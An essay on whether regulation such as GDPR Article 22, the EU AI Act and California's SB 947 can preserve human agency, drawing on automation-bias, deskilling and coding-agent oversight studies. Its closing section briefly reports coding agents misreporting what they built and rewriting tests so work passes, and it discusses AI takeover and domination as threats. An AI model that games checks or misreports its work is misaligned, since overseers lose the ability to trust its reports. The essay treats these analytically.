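# Can Strict Regulation of Advanced AI Preserve Human Agency?

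## Human agency, two ways to lose it, and two kinds of rule

Human agency is the capacity of people, alone or together, to form their own aims, act on them and so change what happens. A patient exercises it by refusing an operation, and a town by voting down a bypass. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects this capacity because it increasingly does the work through which people used to affect the world, including much of the decision-making. Lawmakers and AI companies have responded with rules, some on how the systems behave and others on how people may use them. It is an open question whether such rules, however strict, could keep human choices effective once AI is better than people at most tasks.

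*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in a way that comes close to agency in this sense. People are in control if they can set attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and then reliably achieve them. Someone who decrees that the sun will rise tomorrow is not exercising control, because it would rise anyway. Under this definition, control also doesn't have to be over some other thing. A farmer who has a good harvest but can't cook goes hungry, and people can similarly lose control of what they care about without any AI gaining it.

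Delegating authority is different from losing it, and the worry is delegation that nobody can reverse. A couple who hire an accountant still decide what to do with their money, and they can hire another accountant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) allows that whole societies can likewise give AI a good deal of authority while keeping effective decision rights, replacements for the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

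### Autonomy, the feeling of control, and welfare

Autonomy is governing oneself by values and beliefs that are one's own and not the product of manipulation. It overlaps with agency, but a voter whose ballot the counters throw away may be fully autonomous and still have no agency in that election. Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, splits autonomy into two dimensions. *Authenticity* concerns where a person's beliefs, values and motives come from: they have to be hers, free of manipulative or distorting influence. *Agency* concerns whether she can act on them, which takes meaningful options, the kind that make a practical difference to her life. (Prunkl's "agency" is thus one half of an individual's autonomy. The definition at the start is wider, since it takes in groups and includes the effect on what happens.)

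AI can damage authenticity or agency without damaging the other. Prunkl lists three threats to authenticity: manipulation, which exploits weak points in a person's decision-making; deception; and a quieter process in which people come to want whatever a recommendation system shows them. Agency suffers when a racially biased algorithm keeps patients from health care, when surveillance restricts basic liberties, or when people outsource so many decisions that they lose the competence to make them. Protecting voters from the sort of manipulation that the firm Cambridge Analytica attempted takes entirely different measures from giving the passenger of a driverless car authority over the car. The two also require different evidence. For authenticity, Prunkl borrows the philosopher John Christman's test of whether the person would, on critical reflection, feel alienated from the decision. Records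 of what users clicked cannot show that, so someone has to ask the users.

Feeling in control is different from having control. A person who types one sentence and receives a finished film may feel more powerful than ever, even though the machine determined nearly every detail, while a civil servant who feels like a cog may hold a veto. Definitions tend to combine the two. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a survey in repeated rounds) of 272 experts, lists three possible effects of losing agency and autonomy: people may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become cognitively enfeebled. The first is a feeling and the other two concern capacity, so a rule could make people feel less disempowered without increasing their capacity.

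Welfare is easy to mistake for agency because good treatment looks like respect. In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his 1984 Dewey Lectures, the economist Amartya Sen treated well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person, neither reducible to the other. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and, because it is the better judge, becomes guardian of the species, much as a conservator runs the affairs of an adult who cannot. Krook takes it as a premise that no reward could compensate for this. In support, he recalls the slaveholders' claim that their slaves were happy and answers that captives are never truly happy. That answer weakens his case, because if captives are unhappy, their welfare suffers too, and the example no longer separates welfare from agency. The distinction still holds without the example, since a ward could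 be perfectly content and still decide nothing.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes that such a handover is a loss. It argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues what the relevant people want, might handle hard problems so much better that handing decisions to it would increase people's effective control. That may well be right about achieving goals. But Chin and colleagues' definition also includes setting goals, and a handover satisfies that part only if people continue to choose the goals and can change them later.

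Groups have agency as well, though philosophers dispute this. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats the corporation as the standard legal example. It also records an objection Lewis raised shortly after the Second World War, that only individuals act and answer for their actions, so talk of a group's agency is shorthand for a sum of individual acts. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, hold that an organised group can consist of agents and also be capable of agency itself. Whichever view is right, rules that protect each person's choices do not automatically protect an electorate's. For example, a thousand commuters may each choose freely between navigation apps while their town loses any say over where the traffic goes.

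### Domination and displacement

Domination is being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other ever uses it. The idea belongs to republicanism, a line of political thought that began in classical Rome and owes much of its modern form to the philosopher Philip Pettit. His everyday examples, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), are an employer, a spouse and a local bully. A waitress whose manager can sack her on a whim may never hear a harsh word from him, but she laughs at his jokes and swaps shifts when he asks because she needs the job to pay her rent. On Pettit's account, she is unfree even if he never interferes.

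The rival view equates freedom with non-interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's newer entry, *Republicanism*, points out that on this view, slaves whose master mostly leaves them alone would count as fairly free, and a slave who learned to read his master's moods would become freer. Critics answer that non-domination is only an obscure name for *secure* non-interference. Pettit replies that a reliably kind master provides that security but is still a master. The slaves need a limit on his power or on their dependence, and improving his character provides neither. Bales applies this idea to AI in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, arguing that if capable AI systems ran crucial military and economic functions and used them to gain wealth and political power, people would plausibly live under domination even if the systems never exerted control over anyone.

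Power over somebody is not always domination. Bales uses the example of a basketball coach who decides on training and positions with the team's consent and for the players' good. The newer entry also uses an example from Pettit, in which Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only with at least a day's notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her because she told him to, and he is accountable to her for it. An AI system that holds a user to a limit she set for herself is in roughly Bob's position. The comparison fails if the limit came from a company she has no influence over.

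Republican theorists disagree about what brings power under control. Some require effective rules and procedures that everyone concerned knows, while others require that the people affected by the power control it. The difference matters a lot for AI, because a well-enforced code written by a handful of officials could meet the procedural standard but fail the democratic one.

Displacement is the loss of influence people suffer when nobody needs their work, judgement or consent any more. Bus drivers can stop a city by staying at home, so city officials have a reason to listen to them. Once the buses drive themselves, the drivers are still free to strike, but a strike no longer stops the buses. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, see the same danger for whole populations, because AI that replaces human labour and thought can weaken voting and consumer choice.

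Domination and displacement can each occur without the other. The slaves are dominated but not displaced, because their master depends on their labour. Suppose the bus drivers receive a generous pension that the law guarantees and no official can alter. They have no master, but they have lost their say in the city's transport. Besides domination, Bales names *incapacitation*, the loss of the power to build a flourishing life, and *disenfranchisement*, humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The drivers avoid incapacitation but suffer something like disenfranchisement on the scale of one city. In practice, displacement probably makes domination easier, since people with nothing to withhold are poorly placed to resist.

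### Behaviour rules and use rules

A behaviour rule governs what an AI system itself may do, for example by requiring it to obey a stop command or forbidding it to manipulate users. Such a rule fails if developers cannot get the system to follow it, or cannot tell whether it does. A use rule governs what people and organisations may do with AI, for example by requiring that a human decide whether to dismiss an employee. It fails if a firm ignores it, or complies only formally by having someone approve the AI's recommendations without properly reviewing them.

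The two kinds of rule also address different harms. A ban on manipulation protects authenticity. A rule that an AI system must obey its owner guards against domination by the system but not by its owner. Such a rule does not help the bus drivers either, since an obedient self-driving bus displaces them as much as a disobedient one would. A use rule, perhaps one requiring a human driver, could help them, though passengers would then pay for a driver the bus does not need.

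"Heavily regulated" is also ambiguous. It can mean that there are many strict rules, that authorities enforce the existing rules, or both. One country might have four hundred pages of AI law and three inspectors, while another has a single prohibition and an inspector in every data centre. For the procedural version of republicanism, the relevant sense is enforcement, because constraints control power only if they are effective and hold across a wide range of changed circumstances. A rule that lapses as soon as a competitor pulls ahead would not control power in this sense.

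Having too many rules is a separate risk. The newer entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary community where known, non-arbitrary rules govern the smallest details of life. Its members are largely free of arbitrary power but have hardly any choices left. Use rules bind people, so a government that adopted many of them to preserve human agency could take away some of that agency.

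### AI systems in late 2026

AI agents are systems that use tools to carry out many steps towards a goal, with little human input on each step. They now do a substantial but uneven share of skilled computer work. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. AI models' judgement lags behind. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, according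 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a separate METR study of the AI company Anthropic, which estimated that recent progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own part in the research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* disputes the steeper forecasts, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark charts suggest. In September OpenAI stated that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, which are the kinds of decisions that a rule on human agency would have to reserve for people.

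### Three tests

Whether a rule preserves agency in a particular case depends on three things, for an individual or for a group.

1. *Does the person keep a real option?* The option has to matter to her life, and it has to outlast a change of mood in whoever could remove it. The waitress can decline to swap shifts only while her manager stays patient, so she fails here.

2. *Is she able to use it?* She needs time, information and skill, and a judgement that nobody has manipulated. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies Pettit's standard to a superintelligent AI with governing authority and concludes that a formal power to override it is insufficient if people lack the practical capacity to exercise that power. Independent central banks are tolerable partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate and occasionally do.

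3. *Does using it affect the outcome?* The bus drivers have a legal right to strike and every ability to do so. They fail on this test alone.

Software might pick a warehouse worker for dismissal in a country where a manager must make the final decision. The manager is free to refuse, but she cannot use that freedom well if she has only forty seconds and a score with no reasons attached. And if the software puts the worker back on the list every Monday until somebody approves, her refusal protects him for only a week.

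## Laws that require a human decision: the EU's oversight rules

If the warehouse worker lives in the European Union, two laws are relevant to his dismissal. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone. The AI Act of 2024 bans some manipulative systems and will require that a person be able to oversee and overrule software of this kind. California adopted a narrower rule on dismissals in September 2026. All three laws are based on the assumption that a person with authority over a machine's output will usually correct it when it is wrong. Experiments only partly support that assumption.

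### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still leave the decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Consent must be freely given to be valid, but a borrower who needs the money may feel unable to refuse. A human then steps in only if she asks for one after the software has turned her down.

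The word "solely" leaves a wider gap. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) expect most AI systems to fall outside the GDPR's protection because a human has some part in the decision. A firm could therefore escape Article 22 by paying somebody to click "approve". The EU's data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidelines under which a reviewer counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision.

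The Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, and it replied only in general terms. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) cautiously describes the holding as meaning that producing a credit score *can* be an automated decision. By the same reasoning, the warehouse software's list might count as the decision if the manager approves nearly every name on it. But to prove that, the worker would need to know how often she refuses, and his employer holds those records.

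### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 covers what the AI Act calls high-risk systems. They include software for employment decisions, credit checks, education and the courts, all of which Annex III of the Act lists. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, summarises what the overseers must be able to do:

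- understand the system's capacities and limits;
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or override it;
- stop the system.

Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign human oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. A manager who has forty seconds to review an unexplained score would fall well short of this standard.

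Baum and Laux explain the difference between the two articles by comparing a gate with a switch. Lawyers commonly read Article 22 as requiring a gate, which means that no decision comes out until a human has contributed to it. For example, software with a gate would dismiss nobody until a manager signed. Article 14 requires only a switch, so the system may run by default as long as somebody can stop it or change the result. It could send the dismissal letter at five o'clock unless the manager objected. The AI Act does require a gate for one use, remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

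Requiring human approval also gives people leverage, because they can withhold it. Managers who must sign dismissals can stop them by all staying at home. If the managers only monitor dismissals, the letters still go out in their absence, although the employer would then be breaking Article 26. Article 14 by itself therefore does little against displacement.

The stage at which a person reviews the system's decisions also matters. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a checklist for hiring software, including whether oversight happens after each critical step or only at the end. If a program discards 950 of 1,000 applications before a recruiter opens any, she may have full power over the remaining 50 but never learn of a good candidate among those discarded.

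Enforcing the article will be difficult even where the overseer sees everything. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that she has to protect fundamental rights as well as check accuracy. In hiring, she isn't bound by the provider's statistical definition of fairness and has to consider EU non-discrimination law, which courts have applied largely by context and intuition. She therefore has to use her own judgement, and without an agreed right answer it is hard to show that she deferred too much to the machine. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, says a regulator can check that a firm appointed and trained an overseer, but can't easily tell whether she would overrule the system when it mattered.

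None of these duties applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery and medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Bauer expects that until then, if anything determines whether a firm's human fallback is real, it will be private contracts.

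### California's rule on dismissals

California's law will apply earlier, from July 1, 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on September 30, 2026, according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies *primarily* on one, a human has to corroborate the decision with the data behind the output or with other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* adds that the employer can't use an output that the reviewer fails to corroborate or finds misleading. The employer must tell the employee in writing that the system was the primary basis for the decision and provide a human contact. The employee can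 ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags a worker for chronic absenteeism. A reviewer checks the worker's file and finds that he was on protected leave, so the employer can no longer use the flag as a ground for dismissing him. This requirement is more specific than Article 14 and would help the warehouse worker somewhat, because the reviewer has to look at something besides the score.

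The law is much narrower, though. Newsom had vetoed a 2025 bill that also applied to hiring, promotion and independent contractors. HR Dive reports that he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses that use even innocuous tools. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the narrower bill, citing compliance costs and potential penalties. An employer might avoid the duty to corroborate by claiming that the software was one of several factors. And a reviewer whose task is to corroborate will tend to look for evidence against the worker, which is easy to find if the worker's file is long enough.

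A companion law, SB 951, deals with displacement directly. Employers already have to give notice of a mass layoff, and when automation is the cause, the notice must now name the job functions they are automating and the type of technology. This tells workers why they are losing their jobs but gives them no power to prevent it.

### How often overseers correct the machine

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen reported experiments in which people who saw an algorithm's criminal risk scores added errors and biases of their own. More recent experiments have tested professionals on tasks closer to their work.

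Bauer cites a randomised crossover study of 40 clinicians as an example of how Article 14's demand for alertness can fail. Each clinician diagnosed ruptures of a knee ligament on the same 200 MRI scans twice, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, at least two weeks apart. The researchers had warned them not to rely on the AI completely. Automation bias accounted for 132 of the 290 errors (45.5%) the clinicians made with AI help. In these cases, a clinician who was right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong diagnosis. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

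The experiment was closer to a success for oversight than a failure, though the 45.5% can suggest otherwise when quoted alone. The AI's help raised the clinicians' average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, so the 45.5% is a share of a much smaller number of errors. The AI alone was wrong in about 9% of cases, so the clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, the clinicians who saw it still gave the right answer about two-thirds of the time. When it was right, they went wrong in fewer than 1% of cases.

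*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that had a far worse result. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated only 19.8% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was right. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The results show that a tool can badly mislead even experts once they trust it. They don't predict error rates in a clinic, because the researchers staged both the trust and the errors, and few hospitals would knowingly buy a tool that is wrong 30% of the time.

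Article 14 expects overseers to interpret an AI system's output, but explanations of that output do not always help them. JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports a randomised survey of hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Systematically biased AI models lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and common image-based explanations of the models' output did not mitigate the harm. Chatbots may make the problem worse because their fluent, assured language can convey more confidence than the answer deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

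The largest of these experiments, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covered hiring and lending, which mostly lack the kind of right answer that surgery can later confirm for a diagnosis. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game that measured whether they repaid money, then trained models to predict the results. A "generic" model used gender and nationality among its inputs and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" model left both out. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from the fair model, the generic model or neither. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

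The professionals followed the fair model no more than the generic, discriminatory one. Those without AI favoured women, those with the fair model did not, and those with the generic model discriminated against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians. The researchers had told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, so the kind of warning a compliance officer might write was not enough to prevent it.

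Yet the participants often went against the advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points better, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. People overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences, and they followed the generic one more often when it agreed with them. The advice still changed who got chosen, even though its influence was weak. Participants had only a few euros at stake, and real recruiters might take more care or have less time.

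In an American experiment, people followed AI recommendations more closely. University of Washington researchers asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 jobs, from systems analyst to housekeeper, with simulated AI recommendations. The participants' choices mirrored the racial bias in the recommendations, even when the bias was moderate, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

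### When review adds errors

A human overseer can correct an AI system's mistakes but can also overturn correct results. Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 500 errors. A reviewer corrects 40% of these errors, or 200, but also wrongly overturns 3% of the 9,500 correct results. That adds 285 errors, so the total rises from 500 to 585.

In general, let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct results that she wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*). In the example, *f* would have to be below about 2.1%. The better the machine, the harder this condition is to meet, as the same reviewer's results show at three levels of machine accuracy:

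| Machine's error rate | Errors without review | Errors caught | Correct results overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 240 | 1,440 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 297 | 357 |

The knee study passes easily, because its clinicians caught about 67% of the AI's errors and spoiled less than 1% of its correct results. Other tasks look more like the lower rows of the table. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks and in cases where the AI alone outperformed the human alone. Those losses are relative to the AI working alone, so they don't support Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. In the table, the best machine still leaves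 the fewest errors after review. The reviewer contributes less to accuracy as the machine improves, and her contribution may fall further if she loses skill for lack of practice.

An error count also treats all errors as equally bad. If letting a wrongful dismissal through is at least one and a half times as harmful as wrongly keeping somebody on, the reviewer who raises the total from 500 errors to 585 is still worth having. A better-designed review can also reduce her errors. The knee study estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis in the range where it was more likely to mislead than help would cut automation bias by 41.7%. This estimate was calculated from existing answers and not tested on new readers.

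### What a human decision is worth apart from accuracy

Some of the 285 "wrong" reversals might be acts of mercy. A worker who missed shifts to sit with his dying father may have broken the attendance rule, and software that flags him has applied the rule correctly. But he can explain himself to a manager, who can decide to make an exception, which the table would count as an error. Being heard by someone who can change the result gives the worker a small amount of agency that a more accurate score would not replace.

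The same discretion allows a manager to be arbitrary, so a human decision protects a worker from domination only if somebody can hold the manager to account. The waitress is afraid of her manager's decisions, which are already human ones. In California, employment is "at will" by default, so an employer may generally dismiss somebody without giving a reason. Under SB 947, a manager who can't corroborate the software's output has to discard it, but she may still dismiss the worker because she dislikes him, as long as no other law forbids her motive.

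Appeals may do more for him than routine review. Suppose the 10,000 cases are all refusals, and that 250 of the 500 people the system wrongly refused appeal, along with 250 of the others. Half of the appeals concern real errors. The reviewer, with the same weaknesses, corrects 100 of these errors and wrongly overturns about eight correct refusals, so errors fall from 500 to about 408. Appeals also let the affected person decide when a human steps in. But people with little time, money or confidence appeal less, and they may be the ones the system fails most often.

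Ben Green, one of the two researchers behind the 2019 experiments, was more critical of oversight rules in a 2022 article on government algorithms. He called it "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively, as Wilson and colleagues quote him. He argued that oversight rules do harm because they make flawed systems look legitimate and let agencies "shirk accountability" for the damage. Green wanted agencies to have to show that their form of oversight works, and win public approval, before adopting an algorithm.

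Wilson and colleagues call the language that goes with this *humanwashing*. Like greenwashing, it presents a product as favorably as possible, here by announcing a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person does or whether it has any effect. This can harm the overseer as well as the public. If the warehouse dismisses the wrong man after a forty-second review, the manager who signed the form takes the blame for a result she had almost no power to change.

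Supporters of oversight concede much of this. In 2025, researchers from fields including law, psychology and computer science met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to work out what effective oversight requires. The resulting paper, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), warns that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it. An overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to affect the outcome. These requirements correspond closely to the second and third tests of agency. Her employer has to appoint her deliberately, train her, give her time and make clear who is responsible for what. The paper judges oversight by whether it makes harm rarer and less severe, so a signature on a form doesn't show that oversight is effective.

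They also argue that one overseer is seldom enough. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single AI report, while a system designer watches for a decline in the model's performance over many scans and a compliance officer uses patients' reports to order retraining. In the Joint Research Centre's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) take a similar view. They recommend guidelines on when to override the AI, a way for overseers to justify doing so, and monitoring of the outcomes for bias. Their interviews suggest why individual courage won't be enough. The professionals saw themselves as representing their employers, and they put the company's interests ahead of their own sense of fairness when the two conflicted.

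To meet these conditions, the warehouse would have to give the manager enough time, show her the reasons behind each score, and let her refusals stand. Someone outside her chain of command would have to check how the software treats different groups of workers over a year. These measures cost money, and a firm that bought the software to save on managers has little reason to pay for them unless a regulator insists.

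Green and the Dagstuhl group (Gaube and colleagues) disagree more about what should happen when good oversight is impossible than about what bad oversight looks like. Green would bar the agency from adopting the algorithm, while the Dagstuhl group leaves the question open. A strict reading of Article 14 supports Green's position, since a high-risk system that nobody can effectively oversee does not comply and its provider may not sell it in the EU. From December 2027, regulators will have to decide whether they are willing to take a useful and mostly accurate product off the market for that reason.

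## Whether supervisors keep their skills: colonoscopy and coding agents

A supervisor who starts out competent may not stay competent, because the machine now does the work that taught her to judge it. She keeps the right to override it but gradually loses the skill to do so well. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how this happens in industrial plants.

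As a machine improves, its operator has to step in less often, so she is less practised when she does. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments. After months of watching a computer do it, she overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged. Yet she takes over only when something has gone wrong, and she then needs more skill than usual.

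The operator also loses her feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Watching a screen is a poor substitute, since even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. The first automated plants worked partly because the people monitoring them had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have those skills. The workers at one plant seem to have minded the loss, because they switched the process to manual on night shifts unless managers were present.

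### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared these unassisted examinations with those from the three months before the tool arrived. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its introduction,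 to give the doctors time to get used to it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

Their unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The "20% worse" in the headline of Rogelberg's *Fortune* report (2025) is the relative change. The number of advanced adenomas the doctors found per examination hardly changed.

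The study can't establish that AI caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre España (2025) that the extra workload might explain the result. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no record of how long each doctor spent looking.

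The drop was also larger among the five female doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, from 25.2% to 22.4%. The men's drop could be chance. Doctors or centres with unusually high rates in one period tend to be closer to average in the next, whatever happens in between.

Another figure from the study makes explanations other than deskilling, such as workload, harder to dismiss. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below their unassisted rate before they had the tool. If AI normally helps, something else may have lowered detection in those months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that deskilling lowers the unassisted results in AI trials, which makes the tools look better than they are.

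If AI was responsible, it's more likely that the doctors' habits changed than that they forgot what an adenoma looks like. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and their performance changed in about three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less focused and motivated when they worked without AI, and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on.

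### Later studies of the same question

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
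|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI while it was on, and may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so deskilling might disappear once doctors stop using the tool.

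A Japanese study weakens that explanation, because its doctors also alternated between rooms with and without AI, yet it found no decline in their unassisted detection. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at one hospital. Doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. But doctors could have improved over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. The team concedes in its *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the studies differ too much for definitive conclusions.

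Two larger studies have failed to confirm the Polish result, so for now it remains a warning. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched the literature on clinical reasoning and found no other direct evidence of deskilling. A separate worry is that doctors who train with AI may never develop the skill to work without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had used AI later performed better, but the study followed only six doctors.

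### Programmers who approve what they haven't read

Coding agents are AI agents that write and run software, which makes the programmer a supervisor. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting *approval fatigue*, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

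In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on most plans, replacing most approval prompts with an automatic classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most commands are safe. In a more informative test, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier caught 89%, according to the technology blog Hyrax, which relays Anthropic's numbers. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, so an outside replication would be valuable.

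The decline within a session is a loss of attention that a rest might reverse, so it doesn't show that anybody became a worse programmer. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a study by Balepur and others that comes closer to showing this. People with coding agents did better on a first task but understood the code less, and most of their advantage disappeared when they had to extend the program without the agent. They lacked knowledge of one particular program, much as the plant operator lacked a feel for the process. This doesn't show whether they would also have been worse at writing a new program.

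Many programmers have responded by checking the agent's plan and leaving most of the code unread. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers treated a good plan as evidence of good work and looked closely at the code mainly where tests failed. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also found that developers concentrated on planning, and some had several agents criticise a plan to find its gaps. This division of labour is partly sensible, because people decide what the software is for in the plan. One developer in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) says that code is much easier to review when it started from your own specification.

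Hyrax infers from a 39% rejection rate that developers read plans carefully. But the rate may also be high because a plan is a draft. Even a developer who reads a plan carefully has to trust that the agent followed it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) notes failures in which an agent built, or reported having built, something other than what the developer intended. Passing tests are weak reassurance, because agents sometimes rewrite the tests.

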